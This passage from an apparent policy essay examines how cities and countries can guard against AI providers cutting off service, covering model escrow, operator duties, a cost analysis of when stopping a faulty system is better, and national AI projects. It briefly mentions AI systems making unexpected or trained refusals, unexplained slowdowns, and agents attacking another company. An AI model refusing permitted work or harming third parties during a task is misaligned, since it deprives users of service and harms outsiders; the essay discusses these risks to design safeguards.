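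Companies can prepare for such an order. In April 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court to fight any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it lost. A similar arrangement for AI would put a copy of the model with a trustee, who could release it if the operator stopped serving. The trustee would need good security because the copy could be stolen. Export controls might forbid the arrangement or block the copy's release, so the arrangement would have to be in place before a dispute.

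None of these rules binds an AI system, since a court can't fine it or hold it in contempt. A legislature can instead require the operator to test for unexpected refusals, keep a replacement ready and report unexplained slowdowns. These requirements help only while the operator still controls the system. Contract and property rights of the kind Salib and Goldstein propose would give the system something a court could take away as a penalty.

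### When stopping is the safer choice

A duty to keep a service running can be dangerous when the service has gone wrong. If an operator's agents are attacking another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the operator has to be able to stop them without waiting for a hearing.

Suppose a provider discovers a fault with a 1% chance each day of causing 5,000 in damage. The expected damage is 50 a day, and stopping the system would cost the city and the provider a combined 35 a day, so it is better to stop. If the provider is liable for the damage, it has good reason to stop, because stopping costs it only 17.5 a day. But if a continuity rule adds a fine of 40 a day, stopping costs the provider 57.5 a day, and it does better by leaving the faulty system on.

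California has dealt with this conflict in its electricity supply. In October 2019 the utility PG&E cut off power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses during high winds to prevent its power lines from starting fires. The state's regulator allows such shutdowns but expects utilities to warn customers, look after people who rely on medical equipment and justify the decision afterwards. The regulator later penalised PG&E $106 million, largely for failing to warn people properly.

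AI operators could have a similar right to stop at once if they told a regulator within hours and let independent engineers examine the evidence within days. They would not be fined for a stoppage that passed this review. The rule could also bar them from demanding a higher price or a longer contract before restarting. A false alarm would be much less useful for bargaining, and an operator with a real alarm would lose nothing by raising it. Some indirect pressure would remain, because the city would learn from any long shutdown how much it needed the provider.

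The reserve of trained people also helps here, because officials are more likely to approve a shutdown, and operators to propose one, if the ambulances will keep running.

### The limits of self-sufficiency

Some governments want to build their own AI industries to protect themselves from foreign cut-offs. The British trade body techUK argued in November 2026 that "UK financial services don't need to own the tech stack to be sovereign", according to Wraight. It thinks control and a choice of suppliers matter more than ownership. TechUK represents technology companies, some of which would lose business if customers built their own systems. A choice of suppliers protects well against a cut-off by a single operator, but if all the suppliers are American, it gives little protection against a US government order to stop service.

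Separate national projects would also repeat much of the same work. If ten countries each spent €500 million a year on models of similar quality, they would spend €5 billion a year in total. A shared project might cost little more than one national project. Each partner could keep a complete copy of the model, whereas partners who share a power station depend on whoever controls the switch. The partners would still depend on one another for improvements, and any hidden fault or trained refusal would be in every copy.

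Even a national model runs on imported chips. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus uses processors from Nvidia, an American company that relies on factories in Taiwan for its most advanced chips. Those factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Few countries could reproduce this chain at a price they would accept.

Losing access to new chips, however, causes harm more slowly than losing a hosted service. An operator can end a service within an hour. If a country's chips last five years on average and are evenly spread in age, an embargo removes about a fifth of its capacity in the first year, unless the seller can disable chips remotely. The country also couldn't expand its capacity, so with demand for AI rising quickly, it might run short well before its old chips wore out. But it would still have months to ration its computing power, find other suppliers or negotiate.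 A national model can therefore weaken the threat of a sudden stoppage without making the country independent.
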